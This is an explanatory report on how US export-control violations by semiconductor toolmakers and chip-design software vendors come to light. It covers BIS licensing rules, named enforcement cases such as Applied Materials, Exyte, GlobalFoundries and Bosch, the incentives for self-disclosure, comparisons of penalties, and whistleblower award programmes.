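# How export violations by chip toolmakers and design-software vendors come to light

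## What is an export violation here, and how does a case move from discovery to penalty?

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most controls on chip technology. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2020 BIS has used them to limit what Chinese chipmakers can buy, and some suppliers have sold to those chipmakers without the required licences.

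Some of those suppliers are toolmakers, which sell the machines that turn blank silicon wafers into chips, along with parts and consumables for the machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the big American ones. A typical product is the ion implanter, which fires charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Other suppliers, such as Cadence Design Systems, sell electronic design automation (EDA), the software and hardware that engineers use to design a chip and check the design before manufacturing. Shipping a machine abroad and sending software abroad as a download are both exports, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any "actual shipment or transmission" out of the United States.

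An export violation in this trade is usually a shipment or transfer made without a required US licence. BIS can also charge people who attempted such a shipment, or who caused or helped someone else to make it.

### When a sale needs a licence

Three facts determine whether a seller needs a licence, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*: what the item is, which country it will end up in, and who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and a chart showing which reasons for control apply to each country. Items that the EAR cover but the list does not describe fall under EAR99, a catch-all for ordinary goods, and can go to most buyers in China without a licence.

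Whether a seller needs a licence can also depend on the buyer. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that it regards as a risk to US national security or foreign policy. For most parties on it, a seller needs a licence for everything the EAR cover, including EAR99 goods, though BIS sets the scope entry by entry. The most important buyer here is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. Before September 2020, it could buy most American chipmaking tools without a licence. On 25 September 2020, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the agency told Applied Materials by letter that certain items now needed a licence if they were going to SMIC. On 18 December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which extended the requirement to every item under the EAR.

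Exporters can still supply a company on the Entity List if BIS grants a licence. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for listed companies, most of them for SMIC and the electronics group Huawei. It counts only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025.

A hypothetical sale shows how US export rules follow an item abroad. A firm in Ohio makes pressure gauges, which are EAR99, and sells a hundred of them to a distributor in Singapore. This export needs no licence. The distributor then ships the gauges to a trading company in Shanghai. BIS calls this a reexport because the gauges move from one foreign country to another. It needs no licence either, because the trader is not on the Entity List. Six months later, the trader delivers the gauges to a Shanghai chipmaker that is on the list. BIS calls this an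 in-country transfer, which is a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country. This transfer needs a US licence because the chipmaker's entry covers all items subject to the EAR. Without a licence, the delivery is a violation, even though no American took part in it and the gauges stayed in China.

With slightly different facts, a different shipment would have been the violation. If the Singapore distributor had shipped straight to the chipmaker, the reexport would have been unlawful. If the Ohio firm had known from the start that the gauges were going to the chipmaker through Singapore, its own first shipment would have needed the licence, because BIS treats an export that only passes through a country as an export to its final destination.

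The case of Exyte, a German company that plans and builds chip factories, resembles the invented sale. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* covers about 884 EAR99 items, nearly all flowmeters and pressure transmitters, worth roughly $2.85 million. Between March 2021 and March 2022, Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver them to SMIC's Beijing company. The subsidiary knew who the end user was but did not realise that a delivery between two firms in China could need a US licence.

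The EAR can also cover goods made outside the United States. For a sale to China, a foreign-made product is generally covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, and for some chipmaking equipment BIS sets the threshold at zero. A separate rule covers specified types of tool that are built abroad with certain US technology, or that contain a chip from a plant that depends on such technology, although BIS allows exclusions. Further work abroad does not necessarily change the status of an item that started out American. Applied Materials wrongly assumed that it did for ion implanters that it began building in Massachusetts and finished in South Korea.

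It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a given sale was unlawful, partly because BIS can put a licence requirement on named companies by private letter (an "is-informed" letter) without first writing a rule. It did this to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in 2022, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. In 2026 it reportedly wrote to the same three companies about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker (TrendForce, *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry*, 2026).

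Ownership can also make it unclear whether a sale is a violation. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a supplier may sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker if no other control applies. An American machine inside a listed factory does not prove a violation either, because the sale may predate the listing. SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion, and BIS notes that many of them are still running.

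### Who investigates, and what each can impose

BIS has its own investigators, the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), whose cases can end in civil penalties. In a civil case, BIS generally does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. Exyte paid $1.5 million, a little over half the value of the goods, for deliveries it had not recognised as restricted. The maximum penalty per violation is the larger of a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials' penalty of $252.5 million was exactly twice the value of its shipments. BIS can also order a company to audit itself or bar it from exporting. It can suspend the bar for some years on condition that the company pays and completes the audits. For a toolmaker that earns most of its revenue abroad, a bar that took effect would probably hurt far more than the fine.

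Most matters end with less publicity. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions across all industries and sent 455 warning letters, which it does not ordinarily publish. The 53 actions brought in about $108 million, including $95 million from Cadence. A count of published penalties therefore excludes any violations BIS resolved with a warning letter.

Only the Justice Department can bring a criminal case. Its National Security Division oversees export prosecutions from Washington, and US attorneys, the federal prosecutors for each district, usually bring them in court. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. A convicted person faces up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and the loss of the proceeds. The same conduct can lead to a BIS case as well. Cadence, for example, settled with BIS and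 pleaded guilty in a parallel prosecution.

The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) also investigate export crimes. The FBI often finds cases through counterintelligence, and HSI through smuggling and customs work. Neither can fine a company. They take their evidence to prosecutors, as OEE does when a case looks criminal. OEE co-led the investigation behind a March 2026 indictment in New York, in which prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. Because the agencies share information and work cases together, the agency named at the top of a press release may not be the one that learned of the case first.

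BIS also reports that its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, but that total is a poor measure of enforcement against chip suppliers. The first three cases listed involve an unlicensed money-transfer business that served Russian enterprises, drones for drug smuggling, and guns for Mexico.

### From conduct to penalty

In the version of the gauge example where the Ohio firm knew where the gauges were going, the case begins in January, when a clerk at the Shanghai trader emails BIS about the delivery. OEE spends the spring reviewing shipping records, and in June it serves the Ohio firm with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The firm has public shareholders, and in August it mentions the subpoena in its quarterly report to them. In September a news agency publishes a story naming the Chinese buyer. Three years later the firm signs a settlement, and BIS publishes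 it.

The discovery in this case is the clerk's email, because that is when an enforcement authority first learned of the sale. Investors learned of it from the quarterly report in August, and newspaper readers learned in September, but neither the report nor the news story contained anything new to the government. People easily confuse discovery with publicity because the August notice is the earliest event that outsiders can see. They may work back from it and wrongly credit the discovery to the subpoena, the company's candour or the press.

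A subpoena is a better guide than a news story to when investigators first suspected a violation, but it gives only the latest possible date. They may have had reason to send it for a week or for two years. The company's notice to investors is even less precise. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose legal trouble that investors would consider material, but the company initially decides what is material, so the notice may come long after the subpoena or not at all. Privately held companies have no such duty to the public.

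Press reports need the most care because a story may either publicise a discovery that somebody else made or be the discovery itself. A journalist who writes about an existing inquiry has usually spoken to people who already know of it, but reporters sometimes find a sale that officials had missed. The order of events helps to separate the two. A story published after the subpoena did not start the case, while one published before it may have, although officials could already have been investigating without telling anyone.

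Not every case goes through all these steps. A company that reports itself may hand over the records before anyone demands them. An inquiry can stall when the evidence is in another country, because BIS's rules commit its officials to act consistently with the host government's laws as far as possible.

In the last stage of a civil case, BIS usually sends the company a proposed charging letter with its allegations, the two sides sign a settlement agreement, and a senior BIS official issues an order that makes the terms binding. A company that refuses to settle can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. A criminal case ends in a plea, a trial or a dismissal. Both kinds of case are slow. In BIS's Exyte case, the last delivery took place in March 2022, and the acting director of export enforcement signed the settlement in December 2025.

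### Why the papers seldom give the origin

Settlement papers are the fullest public record of most cases, but they are poor evidence of how a case began. A charging letter must state the essential facts of the violation, the rule the company broke and the sanctions it faces. How BIS learned of the violation is not part of the offence, and no rule requires BIS to publish it. No one compels BIS to disclose it later, either. When Exyte settled, for example, it gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so no judge examined where the evidence had come from. BIS agreed to publish the charging letter, the settlement agreement and the order.

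Officials also have reasons not to disclose how a case began. If BIS identifies an employee who reported an employer, it exposes that person to retaliation and discourages others from reporting. If a lead came from an intelligence agency, the source is likely to be classified. Federal law restricts what BIS may release from licence applications and other confidential information it collects. The company, too, is reluctant to sign a text that embarrasses it more than the settlement requires.

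Self-disclosure is the exception, because the company wants its report in writing: it normally counts in the company's favour when BIS sets the penalty. BIS records in the Exyte papers that the company investigated the transfers and voluntarily disclosed them, though the order does not date the disclosure. In the Applied Materials order, by contrast, BIS cites its investigation and quotes the company's internal documents but does not explain what prompted the investigation.

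The public record therefore tends to identify cases that began with the company's own report, but not how other cases began. A missing origin is weak evidence that the company did not come forward first, because a company that had done so would have pressed for the credit. It does not indicate whether the case began with an informant, an intelligence report or a routine check.

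## When do companies report their own violations?

A company's report of its own violation is formally called a voluntary self-disclosure, and the EAR generally do not require one. In the published chip cases, the companies that disclosed violations reported mistakes, or what they described as mistakes: a wrong entry in shipping software, a misunderstanding about deliveries inside China, and a misreading of the rule on foreign-made goods. A company that broke the rules on purpose has less reason to report itself because it has more to fear from prosecutors.

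### From first notice to full account

Suppose the Ohio gauge maker's export manager is going through old orders on 1 March and discovers, before anyone else does, that the firm has been sending gauges to the listed chipmaker through Singapore without a licence. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* sets out what the firm should do if it decides to report.

A company first judges how serious the violation is. For minor or technical violations, such as immaterial errors in an export filing, a short report is enough, and the company can submit a quarter's worth together. The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) generally closes these cases within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. A longer procedure is needed if the violation has aggravating features, such as recklessness or the involvement of managers, or if the company is unsure how to classify it. Repeated sales to a listed chipmaker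 would probably require the longer procedure.

Under that procedure, the firm emails OEE a first notice as soon as possible, naming a contact and briefly describing the suspected violations. OEE confirms the date it received the notice, and the firm has 180 days from that date to deliver a full narrative. If OEE receives the notice on 1 March, the deadline is 28 August.

The firm spends those months reviewing its exports, and OEE recommends going back five years. In its narrative, the firm has to explain how and when each violation happened, identify everyone involved, and give the value and classification of the goods. It attaches invoices, shipping papers and relevant correspondence. A company official certifies that the whole account is true, and a false statement in it would be a further violation.

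Sending the first notice early can help a firm that later finds more unlawful sales during its review. If the firm includes those sales in a timely narrative, BIS treats them as disclosed on the date of the first notice. Anything the firm leaves out earns no credit. The director of OEE can extend the narrative deadline, sometimes on condition that the firm agrees to pause the statute of limitations. Missing the deadline is not a separate violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the credit.

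BIS also gives no credit for a report if, before OEE receives it, any US agency has both learned substantially the same thing from another source and opened an inquiry into it. The company usually cannot check whether this has happened. If HSI opened a file on the gauges in February, the firm's 1 March notice comes too late, even though nobody at the firm knew about the file.

Because the test has two parts, a company can earn credit for a disclosure without being the first source. If the Shanghai clerk emailed BIS in January and no official had acted on the message by March, the firm's report could still qualify. The settlement would then credit the firm, even though BIS first learned of the sale from the clerk. This is probably rare, but it means a disclosure recorded in BIS's papers is strong evidence, though not quite proof, of how a case began.

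Senior management must also know of the report and authorise it. An employee who writes to BIS without that approval is an informant, and the company gets no credit for the letter.

After a significant disclosure, OEE investigates. It may take no action, send a warning letter, bring charges or refer the case to the Justice Department. Meanwhile, the company needs BIS's permission for many further dealings with the items involved, because by reporting it has shown that it knows a violation may have occurred. For a toolmaker, those dealings can include servicing the machine.

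### What a disclosure is worth at BIS

OEE sets penalties in settlements by following BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. The starting point, or base penalty, depends on whether the company reported the violation and whether the case is "egregious", BIS's term for a particularly serious one. The director of OEE decides that second point, mainly by looking at wilfulness or recklessness, what managers knew, and the harm to US security or foreign policy. For a single unlicensed sale worth $10 million, the base penalties are:

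| How BIS learned of it | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Any other way | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

Disclosure therefore halves the ceiling in either column. OEE then adjusts the figure up or down for factors such as cooperation, improvements to the compliance programme, and whether BIS would probably have granted a licence. The result cannot exceed the statutory maximum, which is $20 million in this example.

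Until September 2024, the base penalty in an ordinary case could not exceed $125,000 for a disclosed violation or $250,000 for an undisclosed one. When BIS removed these caps in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), it gave the example of a disclosed transaction worth $100 million, for which it considered a $125,000 penalty too small to deter violations. The ceiling for that transaction is now $50 million. The change raised the maximum base penalty for large violations, whether or not the company disclosed them, but it also increased the potential savings from disclosure. In BIS's example, the most that disclosure could take off the base penalty rose from $125,000 to $50 million.

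The same rule added to the EAR a policy that Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, had announced in April 2023. Previously, a company that found a serious violation and chose not to disclose it lost only the discount. Now BIS can also count that choice against the company and raise the penalty, or bring charges where it might otherwise have sent a warning letter. BIS also deleted a note in the guidelines under which failing to file a disclosure did not count as concealment. As of June 2026, BIS had not changed the guidelines again.

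This threat applies only to a company that has found a significant apparent violation and deliberately chosen not to report it. A company that never looks for violations does not trigger it, though BIS can still penalise that company more heavily for ignoring warning signs or running a poor compliance programme. If a violation already merits the statutory maximum penalty, BIS cannot raise the penalty further for a failure to report.

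### What the Justice Department offers, and the Bosch case

The prospect of a halved civil penalty does little to reassure a company that fears prosecution if it discloses a violation. BIS can refer a disclosed case to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide for themselves how much weight to give the disclosure.

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single corporate self-disclosure policy for all its divisions. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions under which prosecutors will decline to charge a company. The company must report the misconduct to the appropriate part of the department, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly, and there must be no aggravating circumstances that would warrant prosecution. The National Security Division's earlier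 policy was less generous. A company that did all this could generally expect no criminal fine and a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge it if it meets certain conditions, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*.

Prosecutors generally give no credit to a company that reports a violation only to BIS, although they may make an exception if it did so in good faith. A company that believes its case is purely civil and tells only BIS could therefore give the government evidence of a crime without earning that credit.

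The National Security Division first declined to prosecute a case under the policy in June 2026, when the company involved was Robert Bosch, the German engineering group. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72 million worth of software and of sensors for products such as phones, without licences. Bosch had made the goods outside the United States and shipped them from there, but they still needed licences because a rule covers products for Huawei if the factory equipment used to make them derives from certain US technology.

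Bosch, whose US export compliance team had two people, had missed several warnings. Other companies had asked Bosch or its subsidiary whether the rule might apply, and one had mentioned the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for breaking it. Bosch staff kept relying on their mistaken reading of the rule.

The Justice Department (2026) wrote to Bosch's lawyers that the company had disclosed the matter to prosecutors and to BIS while its internal investigation was still going on. The letter does not date the disclosure. Prosecutors credited Bosch with cooperating and with adding 66 people to its trade compliance staff. Their decision does not protect individuals, and they may reopen the case if they learn something that changes their assessment.

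BIS still charged Bosch with 109 violations in its *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) and imposed a penalty of $36,184,680. The penalty was half the value of the sales, the maximum for a disclosed violation in an ordinary case, and more than three times Bosch's $11.4 million pre-tax profit on them.

Bosch had to surrender that profit as a condition of the declination. The Justice Department credited $7.8 million of Bosch's payment to BIS against the $11.4 million, which left about $3.6 million to pay, and BIS suspended about the same amount of its own penalty in return. Bosch therefore paid roughly $36 million in total, about what it would have owed if BIS had acted alone.

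The value of the declination itself is harder to judge, because prosecutors might never have brought a case. They would have had to prove that the violations were wilful, and Bosch called them "unintentional", as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The decision also doesn't guarantee the same result for the next company. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) says that the scale and duration of the conduct and any aggravating circumstances remain central to the department's analysis.

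### Exyte and GlobalFoundries

Exyte's case is the closest of the disclosed cases to toolmaking. BIS charged the company with 13 violations over the deliveries to SMIC, worth $2,850,030. BIS agreed that once Exyte had paid the $1.5 million and met the other terms, the agency would not bring another case over the transactions the company had disclosed.

Exyte's penalty is a little surprising because it was slightly more than the highest base penalty for a disclosed violation in an ordinary case, which is half the value of the transfers, or $1,425,015. OEE either regarded the case as egregious or started at or below that ceiling and adjusted upwards, but the settlement papers do not show which. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) puts the statutory maximum at $5,700,060 and suggests that disclosure probably also helped Exyte avoid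 a ban on exporting.

Between February 2021 and October 2022, GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, made 74 unlicensed shipments of silicon wafers worth $17.1 million. They went to SJ Semiconductor, an SMIC affiliate that was packaging chips for one of GlobalFoundries' customers. BIS fined GlobalFoundries only $500,000.

BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) traces the violations to a data-entry error. When GlobalFoundries set up the customer's account, it listed the customer as the recipient in its shipping system, although the wafers were going to a packager, SJ Semiconductor. The error caused no violations until BIS put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020. After that, the software checked the wrong name and let the shipments through. GlobalFoundries had entered the details correctly for a second customer that used SJ Semiconductor, so the software blocked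 those shipments until BIS granted a licence.

BIS's papers show that GlobalFoundries reported its own violations. The charging letter dates the company's submissions to 8 April and 30 November 2023. The first came more than five months after the last unlawful shipment. In *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments* (2024), the agency attributed a "significant reduction" in the penalty to the company's disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures.

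### Comparing penalties with the value of the sales

Dividing each civil penalty by the value of the unlicensed transactions allows a rough comparison between cases. The table also includes Integra Technologies, which disclosed sales of transistors and related products to Russian end users. The law firm Troutman places it with Exyte and GlobalFoundries in a small group of companies that paid a penalty after reporting their own violations.

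| Company | Value of transactions | Civil penalty | Penalty ÷ value | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 | Yes |
| Integra | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, partly suspended | 0.49 | Yes |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.50 | Yes |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | Yes |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | None known |
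| Cadence | About $45 million | $95 million | 2.1 | None known |
| Coastal PVA | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.25 | None known |

The figures for Coastal PVA, which sells brushes to chipmakers, come from Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026), and the value for Applied Materials comes from Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*. A ratio can exceed 2 when the violations are small, because the statutory maximum is the larger of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was $364,992 in 2024. For a $20,000 shipment, the fixed sum is about 18 times the value.

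The guidelines imply that disclosure cuts a penalty by less than the three quarters or more that the table suggests. The ceiling is 0.5 for an ordinary disclosed case and 2.0 for an egregious undisclosed one. Disclosure accounts for a factor of two in that fourfold gap, and the gravity of the violation accounts for the other factor of two. For example, Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime, while Exyte had misunderstood a rule. If Applied Materials had reported itself and BIS had still considered the case egregious, the base penalty could have reached about $126 million, or a ratio of 1.0.

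GlobalFoundries is even harder to compare with the others. Applied Materials' ratio is nearly 70 times GlobalFoundries', and under the guidelines disclosure can explain only a factor of two. The rest presumably reflects GlobalFoundries' innocent error and good cooperation, along with considerable discretion by BIS. BIS also settled with GlobalFoundries in 2024, under a different administration from the one that settled with Exyte, Bosch and Applied Materials.

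There is also a selection problem. Companies that have made honest mistakes are probably more willing to report them, so disclosed cases would tend to draw lower penalties even if BIS gave no discount. The more useful pattern may be that the penalty was close to half the value of the sales in three of the four disclosed cases. The sample is tiny, but a chip supplier whose disclosure leads to a penalty should probably expect to pay about that share.

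### How many companies report

Most disclosures do not lead to a penalty. In *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, BIS reported that it found no violation in 55 per cent of the disclosures it received and resolved in fiscal 2005, and sent a warning letter in another 42 per cent. These figures are old, but Troutman reports that BIS officials have continued to describe penalties after a disclosure as unusual.

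Yearly totals of disclosures are harder to find. In the 2000s a BIS official, Wendy Wysong, released a table of disclosures filed and resolved each year, which Export Law Blog reproduced. The enforcement summary in BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists 705 detained shipments, 232 seizures and the 455 warning letters, but not the number of disclosures.

For the years in between, officials have described trends but not given totals. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Axelrod said in April 2023 that the fast track BIS had introduced the year before for minor violations had sped up those cases without changing the number of disclosures. Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports an 80 per cent rise in one category of disclosure for fiscal 2023. The new threat against companies that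 don't disclose violations, made halfway through that year, may have contributed. But BIS had also greatly expanded its controls on Russia and China in 2022, so there were more rules that companies could violate.

Few disclosures end in a published settlement, so the known cases understate how often companies report their own violations. Some of the 455 unpublished warning letters probably followed a disclosure.

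### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Suppose a company has found an ordinary violation worth $10 million and expects BIS to impose the full base penalty. It pays $5 million if it reports the violation, $10 million if it stays silent and the government finds out, and nothing if the government never does. At a 50 per cent chance of discovery, silence costs $5 million on average, the same as reporting. A company that weighs only penalties therefore reports when it thinks discovery is more than 50 per cent likely. For an egregious violation, the two penalties double to $10 million and $20 million, so the threshold is the same.

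In general, the threshold is the expected cost of reporting divided by the expected cost of discovery. The invented amounts below illustrate how far other considerations can move it.

| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost of discovery | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $1 million in legal costs either way | $6 million | $11 million | 55% |
| BIS raises the penalty by half for silence | $5 million | $15 million | 33% |
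| One-in-five chance of a criminal case costing $20 million, either way | $9 million | $14 million | 64% |
| The same risk, but a certain declination for a company that reports | $5 million | $14 million | 36% |
| Warning letter for a company that reports, $1 million in legal costs either way | $1 million | $11 million | 9% |

Fear of prosecution has a large effect on whether a company reports. If reporting offers no protection from prosecution, the company has to put the chance of discovery at 64 per cent or more before it comes forward. If prosecutors reliably decline to prosecute companies that report, the threshold falls to 36 per cent. The real policy is less dependable than the one in the table, because prosecutors still judge whether aggravating circumstances exist.

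Legal costs matter most in small cases. For a $100,000 violation and a $200,000 legal bill, reporting saves money only if the company's chance of being caught is above 83 per cent. The bill may be higher for a company that reports, since it has to pay for a five-year review it might otherwise have avoided. And if BIS would have sent only a warning letter anyway, a company that looks only at costs gains nothing by reporting.

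This arithmetic omits several factors. A large toolmaker may report even at a much lower chance of discovery because it cannot risk a ban on exporting. Some companies report because they think they should. Managers may also have their own interests, since disclosure needs the approval of senior management, which may include people who approved the sales, and a declination does not protect individuals.

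Still, the calculation suggests that self-reporting depends heavily on how likely the government is to discover violations in other ways. If managers believe the government has a one-in-ten chance of finding a sale without their help, halving the penalty will not persuade them to disclose it. Anything that raises that chance, such as awards for whistleblowers, should lead to more disclosures even if penalties stay the same.

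### Whether the Exyte penalty discourages reports

Troutman argues that cases like Exyte's could discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Exyte came forward, the goods were ordinary EAR99 items, and distributors had delivered them, yet it paid a penalty of more than half the goods' value. BIS had said in its 2024 rule that it preferred non-monetary penalties in lower-value cases with few aggravating factors. Troutman suggests that if BIS becomes more aggressive towards companies that report, more of them may deal with violations internally.

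The table above shows why this is plausible. A company that expects a warning letter has reason to report even if the chance of discovery is only 9 per cent. If it expects to pay half the value of the sales plus legal fees, the chance must be at least 55 per cent before it has reason to report. EAR99 cases may be especially sensitive to this change, because a company is more likely to have expected leniency for a pressure gauge than for an ion implanter.

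But staying silent about a violation has also become riskier. BIS can now penalise a company for it, and the Applied Materials settlement shows that the agency is willing to impose the statutory maximum on a large toolmaker. A single penalty also may not change many decisions if most disclosures still end in a warning letter. The argument remains untested, because BIS's latest annual report covers a period before the Exyte settlement and its enforcement summary does not count disclosures.

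## What do employees and business partners report?

A company deciding whether to report its own violation has to guess whether someone else will report it first. Its employees are well placed to do so, as are the firms that distribute, transport or compete with its products. How often they do so is unknown. Officials have not publicly credited a whistleblower in any case against a toolmaker or EDA vendor. The main US programmes that pay for tips do not clearly cover an unlicensed sale to a Chinese chipmaker, although a bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would change that.

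### Where an insider can take a tip

A logistics analyst at a toolmaker who notices that machines sold to a distributor are ending up at SMIC can report this to BIS anonymously, by phone or through a form on the BIS website. BIS accepts tips about any violation of the EAR, however small, but doesn't pay for them.

Three other agencies offer money for tips. The Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers in August 2024 and extended it to more types of crime in May 2025. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, covers money laundering and sanctions violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers violations of securities law, so its programme could help the analyst if her employer has public shareholders.

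| Channel | Offences covered | Minimum recovery | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS tip line | Any violation of the EAR | None | None |
| Justice Department pilot | A list of corporate crimes, including sanctions offences and customs fraud | More than $1 million in net forfeiture | Up to 30% of the first $100 million and up to 5% of the next $400 million |
| FinCEN | Money-laundering rules and sanctions | More than $1 million in monetary sanctions | 10–30% of the amount collected |
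| SEC | Securities law | More than $1 million in monetary sanctions | 10–30% of the amount collected |

The three programmes that pay for information are open only to individuals, who must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. The Justice Department also excludes anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime, though not someone who played a minimal role.

Trade compliance officers may be the people most likely to spot an unlawful sale, since looking for such sales is their job. The SEC generally won't pay compliance staff for what they learn at work unless an exception applies, such as having told the company at least 120 days earlier. The Justice Department's pilot has a similar exclusion. FinCEN's statute is more generous, because a report to an employer counts even when making such reports is part of the employee's job.

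### Does a pure export offence qualify?

The Justice Department's list, as amended in 2025, includes sanctions offences, support for terrorist groups, and trade, tariff and customs fraud, but it does not name export-control violations. The National Security Division's role in export prosecutions does not show that they are excluded, because the division also handles sanctions prosecutions, which are on the list.

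The wording is the bigger obstacle. Sanctions and export controls are separate areas of US law, mostly run by separate departments, and a drafter who meant to cover export controls too could easily have named them. A whistleblower might try to bring a chip case under customs fraud if the seller also lied about the destination in its export filing. But that category seems aimed mainly at importers who evade duties, and awards under the pilot are discretionary, so the whistleblower could not make the department accept the wider reading.

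FinCEN's statute is clearer. Its award provision covers the Bank Secrecy Act, which contains the main money-laundering rules for banks, and three sanctions laws, most importantly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It does not list the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS now enforces the EAR.

Part of the confusion comes from the period between 2001 and August 2018, when BIS's permanent export statute had lapsed and presidents kept the EAR in force through the emergency powers act. An unlicensed export in 2016 could therefore violate a law that FinCEN's programme now covers. The sales to SMIC that led to the recent penalties all came after that period. Treasury has SMIC on its own list, but that list stops Americans from buying the company's securities and does not restrict what they sell to it.

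A tipster could still receive an award if a case involves both export-control and sanctions violations. If a toolmaker sold through a distributor whose property Treasury had blocked for supplying Russia, the sale might violate both sanctions and the EAR. FinCEN can pay awards on a related case brought by another agency once it has a qualifying case of its own. BIS's Matthew Axelrod was probably referring to this in April 2023 when, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, he noted that rewards may be available when a tip also covers a potential sanctions violation.

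To qualify for an SEC award, a whistleblower must report a securities offence. For example, a listed toolmaker might have told investors that it complied with export rules when its managers knew otherwise, or kept false records of its sales. The unlicensed sale would only be evidence of that offence. If the SEC won more than $1 million, it could also pay the whistleblower a share of what the Justice Department recovered using the same information. It could not pay a share of a BIS penalty, because its rules for related cases cover the Justice Department, certain financial regulators and some others, but not BIS.

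### What a $100 million forfeiture would pay

Suppose the analyst's tip leads to a criminal case in which the toolmaker forfeits $100 million in proceeds from the crime. Suppose also that one of its offences is on the Justice Department's list, and that there are no victims to compensate or costs to deduct.

Under the pilot, she could receive up to 30 per cent of the $100 million, or $30 million. If nothing counts against her, the department presumes that it will pay the full 30 per cent of the first $10 million, or $3 million. It has discretion over the other $27 million. If deductions reduced the net forfeiture to $90 million, her maximum would fall to $27 million. Above $100 million the maximum rate drops to 5 per cent, so a net forfeiture of $300 million would raise her maximum by only $10 million, to $40 million.

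If a company forfeited $100 million, FinCEN would pay the whistleblower nothing, even in a sanctions case, because its statute excludes forfeiture from the amounts it uses to calculate awards. If the company had paid the $100 million as a penalty instead, she would be due between $10 million and $30 million. The SEC might pay a similar share of the forfeiture, but only after bringing a successful case of its own.

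If the offence were purely an unlicensed export, she would probably get nothing from any of them. Cadence's 2025 settlement with the Justice Department included $45 million in forfeitures, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). In a qualifying case with forfeitures of that size, a whistleblower would receive $13.5 million at the pilot's top rate.

### Confidentiality and retaliation

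All four agencies promise to protect a source's identity, within limits. A whistleblower can approach the SEC or FinCEN anonymously through a lawyer but must identify herself before collecting an award. The Justice Department says it will keep her name confidential as far as the law allows. If a case goes to trial, prosecutors may have to give defence lawyers material that identifies her, and they may need her to testify.

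Protection from retaliation is less consistent, and someone who reports only an export violation has the least. The law behind the EAR has no whistleblower provision. An employer that punishes someone for truthfully reporting a federal crime to a law enforcement officer may be committing a crime, but only prosecutors can bring charges, and the employee cannot use the criminal provision to get her job back.

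The SEC and FinCEN laws allow a fired whistleblower to seek reinstatement and double back pay, but they protect only reports about matters those agencies enforce. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's law protects only people who have reported to the SEC itself. An employee who tells her manager and is fired the next day has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That law protects internal reports at listed companies about securities fraud and certain other frauds, so it may not cover a report about an unlicensed shipment. The Justice Department's pilot gives her no right to sue, though prosecutors can hold retaliation against a company when they decide how much credit it deserves for cooperating.

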